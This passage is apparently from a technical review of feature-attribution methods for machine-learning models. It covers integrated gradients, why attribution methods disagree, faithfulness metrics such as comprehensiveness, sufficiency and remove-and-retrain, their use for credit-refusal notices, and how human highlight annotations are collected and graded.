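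$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In their example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

For the spam filter, the path starts at (0, 0), an email with neither word, and raises both cues together, so that *a* = *b* = *α*. The score of *a* is the integral, from *α* = 0 to 1, of 1 − *α* under OR and of *α* under AND, which is 1/2 in both cases.

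In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually suffice, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The exact scores add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, so one can check the approximation by comparing its total with that difference. With 20 steps, the AND rule gives each cue 0.525, for a total of 1.05 instead of 1. With a single step and a reference of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input.

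The table collects the scores for cue *a*. Those for *b* are the same.

| Method | OR | AND | Model calls for *M* features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | *M* + 1 |
| LIME, if each deletion halves the weight | 1/3 | 2/3 | user's choice, such as 5,000 |
| ContextCite, in log-odds | 4.6 | 4.6 | user's choice, such as 32 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2^*M*, or a sample with KernelSHAP |
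| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |

Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, give credit to both redundant cues but cannot tell the two rules apart.

The scores also depend on the reference. If the reference is (1, 0), an email that already contains "winner", integrated gradients gives (0, 1) under AND and (0, 0) under OR. Sarpong and Commey use the same AND example and call it "disagreement without error", since each answer is correct for its own comparison. The example is also a numerical version of the two wires case.

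Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that gives an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. Neither of these references is neutral. With a black image as the reference, the factor *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the input, so the black parts of an object get no credit even if the model depends on them. The zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training. Other options for text include the average embedding and the embedding of a mask token.

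They also argued for their method from principles, one of which is that two models with identical outputs on every input should get identical scores. This suits an explanation of behaviour, but it means that integrated gradients could never distinguish the ordinary OR filter from the one that looks for "prize" only if "winner" is missing. Their paper claims that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a list of such principles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original claims, and prove uniqueness from four different sets of principles, though their proofs don't determine which reference input to use.

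### Saturation

An output is *saturated* when it is so close to its limit that further evidence barely moves it. Classifiers usually add up evidence on the log-odds scale and convert the total *z* to a probability with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so removing one of Delaunay's two partly redundant cues lowered the log-odds by 1.7 but the probability by less than 0.05, from 0.989. The same drop in log-odds in the middle of the curve, from 0.85 to −0.85, would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30. Gradients also shrink towards the ends, because the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.011 at 0.989.

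Computing scores from log-odds undoes this compression, but it also magnifies differences between probabilities near zero. For example, 0.001 and 0.0001 are both close to zero for most purposes but differ by 2.3 in log-odds. Delaunay found that nearly empty texts, which often have such low probabilities, can then have too much influence on the regression.

Using log-odds instead of probabilities also doesn't correct every ranking. The conversion never changes which of two probabilities is larger, so leave-one-out ranks the features in the same order on either scale. The plain gradient keeps the same order in a two-class model, because every feature's derivative is smaller by the same factor on the probability scale. Methods that average over many inputs, such as KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, can give a different order because the probability scale compresses differences in log-odds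 by different amounts at different inputs.

One of Delaunay's cases shows the difference. The input is an invented emergency note about a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech". It also mentions that he wears glasses for reading and arrived by ambulance "at a relative's insistence". A model gave a 0.987 probability that he needed immediate care. These are the five highest-scoring words for each method.

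| Rank | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes (0.008) | droop (0.061) | slurred (0.154) | droop (1.09) |
| 2 | droop (0.007) | slurred (0.052) | ambulance (0.146) | slurred (1.07) |
| 3 | glasses (0.005) | sudden (0.032) | sudden (0.128) | sudden (1.01) |
| 4 | arrived (0.005) | speech (0.031) | emergency (0.124) | ambulance (0.89) |
| 5 | insistence (0.004) | ambulance (0.030) | droop (0.105) | emergency (0.83) |

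Redundancy is a likelier reason for the odd order of the leave-one-out list than saturation, which is Delaunay's explanation. When "slurred" is removed, "droop" and "sudden" remain, so the model loses little information. Saturation explains why the numbers are so small, but "glasses" would still rank above "slurred" in log-odds.

### Why the methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the L2 norm of the gradient gives the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word. LIME and gradient times input both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names would find evidence for or against that, depending on the method.

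*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) measured agreement between pairs of methods across four text classification datasets. It used Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On DistilBERT, a small language model, integrated gradients had a tau of only 0.10 to 0.13 with DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer. If there are no ties, that means the two methods ordered about 56% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Integrated gradients had a tau of only 0.29 to 0.42 with GradientSHAP, which is essentially the same method averaged over several reference inputs.

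Some of this disagreement is harmless. Jukić and colleagues made up two sets of scores for "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", both of which put nearly all the weight on "great". The other six words have scores between 0.01 and 0.06, in exactly opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, is −0.43, even though both sets support the same conclusion. Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores, is 0.99. They recommend using Pearson's correlation instead, and it was also higher in their experiments. But the correlations for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were still only 0.20 to 0.27 on DistilBERT, so trivial reorderings explain only part of the disagreement.

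Two attribution methods can disagree about a decision and both describe the model correctly. For the spam filter under OR, leave-one-out gives "winner" 0 and the Shapley value gives it 1/2, and both calculations are exact. This contradicts the argument by Jukić and colleagues that a trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a given decision, so that when methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues give another case, in which the output equals the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

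Differences of this kind come from the *definition* of importance, and more computing won't remove them. More computing does reduce *estimation error*, which is the gap between the score a method returns and the exact score under its own definition. The 0.525 from 20-step integrated gradients was an estimation error. LIME and KernelSHAP have this error whenever they sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. When Delaunay compared log-odds KernelSHAP scores from 512 subsets with scores from 1,024, the rank correlation was 0.86. The model, inputs and definition were the same, so the shortfall from 1 is sampling error.

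Rerunning each method with more samples or steps, and with a different random seed, can show why the methods disagree. If a method's scores change between runs about as much as the methods differ from each other, the disagreement may be noise. If each method's scores stabilize but the methods still differ, the disagreement comes from how they define importance.

More samples won't fix a poor additive fit, though it can look like estimation error. On one set of yes/no questions about sentence pairs, Delaunay found that the best additive formula explained a median of only 3% of the weighted variation in the model's probabilities across subsets. The figure for log-odds was 33%, though the two figures measure fit to different quantities. Even exact Shapley values would average effects that vary widely with the other words present.

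Disagreement between attribution methods depends partly on the model, so Sarpong and Commey go slightly too far in concluding that, when methods rest on different choices, it reflects only those choices. If a model adds up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, then leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give identical scores, provided that an absent feature is always set to zero. Their scores differ only when features interact or the output responds nonlinearly to a feature. Jukić and colleagues also raised agreement by changing only the model. They added a training penalty that kept the internal vectors for different words from becoming too similar, which raised the average tau from 0.37 to 0.77 for one model that classified questions.

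Disagreement can therefore be informative once estimation error is small. In the spam filter, a leave-one-out score below the Shapley value indicates that the cues are redundant, and one above it indicates that the filter needs both. Delaunay tests for both cases directly by computing *v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*({*a*}) − *v*({*b*}) + *v*(∅), which takes four model calls. The result is −1 under OR and +1 under AND.

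## Faithfulness metrics and why they disagree

When attribution methods give different scores for the same output, researchers often choose between them with a *faithfulness metric*, which measures how well an explanation fits the model's response to changes in the input. Unlike overlap with a human highlight, a faithfulness metric uses evidence about the model. But there are many such metrics, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

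### How the metrics work

Two widely used metrics come from DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark. They grade a set of features *R*, usually the *k* features with the highest importance scores. As before, *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are present, and *N* is the set of all features. The output here is the probability of whichever class the model predicted for the full input. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in this probability when one removes *R*, and *sufficiency* is the fall when one keeps only *R*:

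$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(R).$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count as signs of faithfulness. Low sufficiency is better because a small fall means that the selected features were nearly enough by themselves. Selecting the whole input gives a sufficiency of 0, so only selections of the same size can be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

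A *deletion curve* tests the whole ranking. One removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. In the version by Samek and colleagues, which Shanklin and colleagues describe, the features are small squares of an image, and random pixels take their place. If *T*ₖ is the set of the top *k* features, the grade after *L* steps is

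$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k)\big].$$

An *insertion curve* plots the model's output as pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the image, starting with the top-ranked ones. A good ranking makes the output rise quickly, so the ranking is scored by the area under the curve.

*Infidelity* grades the importance scores as numerical predictions. Suppose *φ* is the list of scores and one subtracts some change *I* from the input. The scores predict that the output will fall by *φ*ᵀ*I*, which is each score times the change in its feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

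$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower is better. The user has to choose which changes to average over.

*Remove and retrain* (ROAR) works differently, because it involves training new models. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train an image classifier and compute importance scores for every training and test image.
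2. In each image, replace the top-scored 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, up to 90%, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. ROAR grades a method over a whole dataset and says nothing about any single explanation.

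### Opposite rankings

Suppose the spam filter has a third cue, *c*, and its output is 0.6 × (*a* OR *b*) + 0.4 × *c*. An email with all three cues gets 1. The table shows grades for four possible explanations of that output.

| Selected cues | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {*c*} | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 0 | 0.4 |

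Cue *a* does better than *c* on sufficiency because *a* alone produces 0.6 and *c* alone produces 0.4. But *c* does better on comprehensiveness, because *b* makes up for the loss of *a* and nothing makes up for the loss of *c*. The metrics also disagree about pairs, since {*a*, *c*} has perfect sufficiency but {*a*, *b*} has the highest comprehensiveness of any pair.

The deletion and insertion curves also rank the orders differently. Removing the cues in the order *c*, *a*, *b* lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.4 and 1 after each step. The order *a*, *c*, *b* lowers it by 0, 0.4 and 1, so it does worse on deletion. But it does better on insertion, giving outputs of 0.6, 1 and 1, compared with 0.4, 1 and 1 when *c* is added first.

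The infidelity ranking of two attribution methods can reverse depending on how many cues each change removes. Leave-one-out gives the three cues scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, and the Shapley value gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If each change removes one cue, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley value has 0.06. If each change removes two cues, leave-one-out has 0.12 and the Shapley value still has 0.06.

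Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict with one another on a single input. Their example has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Dividing everything by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking. They compare three sets of importance scores, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the top two features in each set.

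| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first set exactly matches the fall in output from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero, but it comes last on both of the other metrics. Features 1 and 2 give an output of only 1 by themselves, and the other two still give 6 without them. The model behaves sensibly, since adding a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real models.

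### What a metric assumes

Shanklin and colleagues break a metric down into three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs given to the model. The *assessment* is the rule for what counts as a good result on each altered input. The *aggregation* is the method of combining those results into one number, usually an average but sometimes a correlation.

They rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve have the same assessment, a fall in the output, and differ only in their comparisons. Sufficiency and the insertion curve both reward a high output from the features kept. Infidelity instead rewards a match between predicted and observed changes.

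From this they argue that most of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what an explanation means, not from measurement error. In the spam filter, for example, every number is exact and the metrics still conflict. A list of words could mean that the output depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Both readings are natural, and they correspond to the earlier necessity and sufficiency tests, applied to sets of features.

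This seems right for the metrics it covers, which all query a fixed model. It leaves out ROAR, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge, and some disagreement between metrics surely comes from bad measurement. But where the claim applies, looking for the most accurate metric won't help resolve a conflict until somebody has decided what the explanation is for.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons therefore have to be faithful, but the rules do not prescribe a method for picking them.

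Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors to name in a notice to a credit applicant, and Shanklin and colleagues use it as a case study. The method groups related columns into factors, such as credit history. It calculates the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and uses Shapley values to divide that difference among the factors. The factors with the largest shares go in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice with the best score on one faithfulness metric. The metric replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and correlates the fall in log-odds with the fraction of the named factors that each group contains.

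They then ask which parts of the metric the purpose of the notice can justify. That purpose gives some guidance on choosing the reference applicant. The bank's illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it and is supposed to show people where they fell short. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score.

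The purpose of an explanation gives much less guidance on how to divide joint effects. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice listing the two largest factors names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure is a mistake in the applicant's file, the applicant would not learn from the notice to check it.

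Comprehensiveness and sufficiency divide over the same case. On the log-odds scale, the numbers are as follows.

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **4** |
| credit use, late payments | 5 | **7** | 6.5 |
| credit use, short history | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The second notice is more useful to an applicant looking for errors. That doesn't make single-factor removal the right rule in general, because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, it would credit neither factor when either one alone is enough for a penalty. They leave the question open, but ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why dividing up a joint effect should determine what an applicant is told.

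### Inputs the model never saw

Removing features can produce an input unlike the training data. The output may then fall because the model has lost information it used, or because the input is unusual.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be. Their classifier correctly classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new classifier, trained on photographs with the same damage, reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged photographs, but the original model couldn't use it in that form.

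In a small test, only four of 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. When the researchers used retraining on real photographs, two popular methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels, but two methods that combine many noisy copies of the scores did much better.

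A drawback of retraining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the new model isn't the one being explained. The earlier loan model, for example, uses the dollar column and ignores the euro column, so correct importance scores rank the dollar column first. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model learns to use the euro column instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the metric rates the correct scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That drop helps detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

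In an example from *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), an input has two binary features, and the label always equals the first. Half of the models rely on the second feature, and an attribution method correctly reports which feature each model relies on. For the models that rely on the second feature, ROAR deletes that feature, and the label can still be fully recovered from the first. A method that always ranks the first feature on top gives no information about any model, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the label.

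Song and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs when they blurred the importance scores before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR grade in 76 of 81 comparisons with one type of filter and in 74 with another. This is probably because ROAR removes pixels in clumps when the scores are blurred. On a set of bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%. ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such confounds, had the same weakness. A better ROAR grade may therefore show only that a method removes more useful parts of the *data*.

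Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when an experimenter replaces input features and a single trained model's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. Their objection is that the model's response to a strange input depends on things like its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to describe. Suppose a model is trained to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the word always gives the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. Every importance score would then depend on an output that the training data did nothing to shape.

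Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs too, by adding to each batch a copy of every text that keeps a random 5% to 50% of its words. Averaged over six datasets, this lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, but it made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word, which had been as large as 10 points between replacing it with a mask token and replacing it with a vector of zeros.

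The new training changed the metrics a great deal. On one set of yes/no questions, the best comprehensiveness found by a random search over selections fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. So a large part of an ordinary model's high score may come from how it reacts to damaged inputs. With this remedy, the explanations apply to the newly trained model, which is an advantage over ROAR if that model is also the one in use, but the remedy can't fix a metric for a model that is already deployed.

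Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to pretraining. Their company's language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, with anything from none to all of the text hidden, so masked inputs are familiar by design. They therefore call scores faithful if the scores predict the effects of interventions (*agreement*) and training covered those interventions (*validity*). The model came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which is a fairly small loss if the explanations matter. But familiar inputs fix only the measurement, and metrics can still conflict, as they do for the three-cue spam filter, which has no strange inputs.

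### Keeping more words

Another response to strange inputs is to alter them less. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) does this with soft versions of both metrics, which drop parts of each word's embedding instead of removing whole words. Soft sufficiency keeps each number in the embedding with a probability equal to the word's importance score, and soft comprehensiveness keeps it with a probability of one minus that score. The soft metrics therefore use the scores themselves, while the ordinary metrics use only the list of top words. Higher is better for both soft metrics.

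However, a method that assigns higher attribution scores overall keeps more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured this on film reviews with a Llama model.

| Method | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
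| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, apparently because they kept about 80 words.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power *α*, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. If four words have scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, an average of 0.95 words are kept. With *α* = 1/2, the scores become 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so an average of 1.5 words are kept, and the words stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

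With this correction, random scores came last on average for soft sufficiency on both Llama and a Mistral model, which is good evidence that the number of words kept had inflated their earlier grade. The corrected soft comprehensiveness is less reassuring, because random scores still beat three of eight methods on Llama and two of eight on Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when the share was above about half, and Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is due to the task's need for context or to the methods ranking the top words poorly.

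### Do removal metrics favour removal-based scores?

Evaluating a removal-based score by removing features is circular. A feature's leave-one-out score equals the comprehensiveness of selecting that feature alone, so no other method can pick a better single feature on that metric. If infidelity uses single-feature removals, leave-one-out scores perfectly by definition.

Tests on real text fit this suspicion. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with integrated gradients on five datasets, and LIME did better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness every time. But a cruder method beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. It tried random selections of words, with the same limit of 1,000 passes through the model, and kept the selection with the best score. A more careful search, which repeatedly swaps one word for another and keeps any improvement, did better still. For very short film-review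 sentences, they also checked every possible selection, as reported in the paper's *Supplement*. The best possible average comprehensiveness was 56.3 points. The careful search also reached 56.3, while LIME reached 52.4.

Hase and colleagues accept that one should search for the selection with the best grade, provided that the metric captures what people want from an explanation and the model's training included incomplete inputs. That is reasonable, but a selection chosen by optimising its grade needs some other test, because the same grade can't also be independent evidence for it.

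The bias isn't universal. Huang and Chan tested two removal-based methods, Value Zeroing and ReAGent, and neither consistently outperformed gradient-based methods when every method kept the same share of words. Removal-based methods seem to do better when their removals closely resemble those in the metric. So when integrated gradients scores lower than LIME, it predicts the effects of that kind of removal less accurately, but it may still accurately describe the slopes between the reference input and the real one.

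### Testing the metrics themselves

Doubts about the metrics led researchers to test them. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) used reliability tests from psychology, which check whether questionnaires measure anything stable. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary of the result, metrics for image explanations did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) introduced *diagnosticity* to compare faithfulness metrics. It is the share of cases in which a metric ranks a real explanation above a random one for the same input. Zhao and Aletras report that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored higher than the other metrics in that comparison. They then ran the test on four text datasets with their own soft versions of these two metrics.

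| Metric | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, but these are poor results. In about six cases out of ten, ordinary comprehensiveness failed to rank the real explanation above the random one. Some of those failures may be ties, which count against a metric and are more common because both metrics treat a rise in probability as no change. The metrics also ranked the attribution methods differently. DeepLIFT had the highest diagnosticity of five methods under soft comprehensiveness and the second lowest under the ordinary version.

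Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that real importance scores are more faithful than random ones. That is plausible on average, but it is close to what the metrics are meant to test. If Hooker and colleagues were right that plain gradients are no better than random for some image models, a metric that correctly scored them no higher than random would have low diagnosticity. Planted cues avoid this problem because they let experimenters know what a model's output depends on.

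Later researchers are more pessimistic about general-purpose metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 conclusion that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They reply that researchers must explain why a metric's target is the right one before asking how well the metric measures it.

### What a good score supports

A comprehensiveness of 0.4 means only that removing these features, in this way, lowered this output by 0.4. If removing random sets of the same size lowers it by much less, these features matter more to this model than most others do, at least when they are removed together. Some of them may still not matter. In the three-cue filter, {*a*, *c*} has a comprehensiveness of 0.4, and all of it comes from *c*.

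Low comprehensiveness doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored an input, because redundancy also lowers the score. Reporting sufficiency as well helps distinguish the two cases. In the two-cue OR filter, *a* alone scores 0 on both metrics, but 0 is a perfect sufficiency score, which shows that the filter doesn't ignore *a*. The two metrics are more useful as separate findings than as a way to rank explanations.

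Sufficiency is hard to interpret in absolute terms because it also depends on the words left out. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a film review in which the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" made a model more confident of a positive verdict than the full sentence did. The other words had lowered the model's confidence, so the sufficiency was negative. Across their datasets, BERT tended to have positive values and the newer ModernBERT negative ones for the same human highlights. Hase and colleagues' search found selections with an average sufficiency of −21 points on a set of medical texts. Such a selection is excellent by the usual rule, but it omits the words that lowered the model's confidence. A reader would need those words to understand why the model was only moderately confident.

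Finally, a metric that runs a fixed model on altered inputs can support conclusions only about the model's behaviour. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, both curves and infidelity give an explanation the same score whether the model is the ordinary OR filter or the filter that checks for "winner" first. This holds even if the explanation names "prize" in an email where the second filter found "winner" and never looked for "prize".

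## What a human highlight records

Every metric in the previous section depends on running the model, but the people who make highlights usually don't see the model or its outputs. They read a text with its correct label and mark the words that justify the label.

### What annotators see and what they mark

Zaidan and colleagues gave annotators film reviews already labelled positive or negative. For a positive review, annotators had to highlight the most important words that would "tell someone to see the movie". The highlights record a filmgoer's reasons, and they were made before the classifier existed. Annotators could skim plot summaries and were told not to go out of their way to "mark everything".

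DeYoung and colleagues later paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the reviews in the same collection. These annotators marked 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.5% under the original instructions. For reports of clinical trials, the shares were 4.5% and 1.4%. An attribution method that picked out exactly the 19.1% of a review that counts as evidence would have a precision of only 0.39 against the shorter highlight, even if its selection included every word of that highlight.

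It is often hard to tell whether a dataset's highlights mark all the evidence or only some of it. DeYoung and colleagues treat the highlights in FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, as complete. Carton and colleagues do not, but they do expect complete highlights in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree about e-SNLI, because its guidelines let annotators mark a single piece of evidence for some labels. They recommend publishing the exact annotation instructions.

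Some highlights come from data collected for purposes other than explanation. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review snippets, people rated phrases for sentiment, and Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to turn the ratings into highlights. The highlights in MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, came from a check that each question required more than one sentence to answer.

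In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They gave crowd workers 100 film-review snippets and 100 common-sense questions, all with the correct answers, and tried seven versions of the instructions. Three workers marked each text under each version. These are the results for four of the versions on the film reviews.

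| What workers had to mark | Average share of words marked |
|---|---|
| Words that support the reviewer's sentiment | 36% |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% |
| Words whose removal would lower the worker's confidence in the sentiment | 21% |
| Parts that support the sentiment, with long phrases as examples | 45% |

The removal wording also produced the most agreement between workers on these reviews. It had workers apply the same necessity test that leave-one-out applies to a model, except that they had to imagine how the removal would affect their own confidence. The wording also changed which attribution method agreed best with people.

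Workers can also be careless. Chiang and Lee warned workers that submissions with no marked words would be rejected, but about 17% of submissions on common-sense questions were still blank when they recruited workers with approval rates above 80%. Other workers marked only the first word of a text. Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers by hand for the comparison of instructions, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the differences in the table.

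Even careful annotators may disagree with the label they have to justify. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a highlight from someone unsure of the label may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They suggest collecting the label and the highlight from the same person, or at least asking whether the annotator accepts the label.

### Evidence that isn't there

In WikiAttack, a dataset of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted personal attacks. Their highlights covered about 35% of the words in abusive comments and less than 5% in harmless ones. A harmless comment contains no attack to highlight, so the right answer is to leave it blank, but Chiang and Lee's rules would have required annotators to mark something.

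The e-SNLI annotators faced a similar difficulty. In one pair, the first sentence says that a shirtless man is wearing white shorts, and the second says that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The pair is labelled neutral because the first sentence doesn't mention running. For neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, and one marked "man" and "running on the sidewalk". Those words show what the first sentence doesn't establish, but they don't justify the label by themselves. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to check whether a highlight can justify a label before using it as a reference.

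Attribution methods have the same limitation as human highlights, since they score only the features that are present. To find out whether a model relies on the absence of insults, one has to add an insult and see whether the output changes.

### Testing human highlights on models

Carton and colleagues took human highlights from six datasets and graded them by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as if an attribution method had produced them. Three datasets involve classifying a single text: WikiAttack, SST and the long film reviews. The other three, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI, require comparing a text with a claim or question. On each dataset, the researchers trained logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older type of neural network for text) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate.

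Sufficiency in this subsection is one minus the fall in probability, which reverses the usual scale, so a higher figure is better. Human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests in five of the six datasets. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the two simpler models.

These results don't by themselves show that people mark the words that simple models use and RoBERTa ignores, because a model whose output hardly changes would give the same pattern. Suppose a random forest gives a probability of 0.60 for the full text and 0.55 for an empty one. If partial texts fall between the two, every possible highlight has a sufficiency of at least 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of at most 0.05, so the high sufficiency doesn't depend on which words the annotator chose.

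Carton and colleagues use four examples to show how a highlight can get a bad or misleading grade. They attribute the problem to the annotator in the first two and to the metric in the last two.

| Text | Highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, with a passage about it | The release date, without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
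| A comment with two personal attacks | One of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" down | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| "makes sense . have a good one ." | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the album example, the annotator left out information needed to connect the date with the claim. In the comment with two attacks, the annotator was told to mark both but missed one, and the other was enough to keep the model's output almost unchanged. This is another case of redundancy, and one attack would still be a good reason to call the comment abusive.

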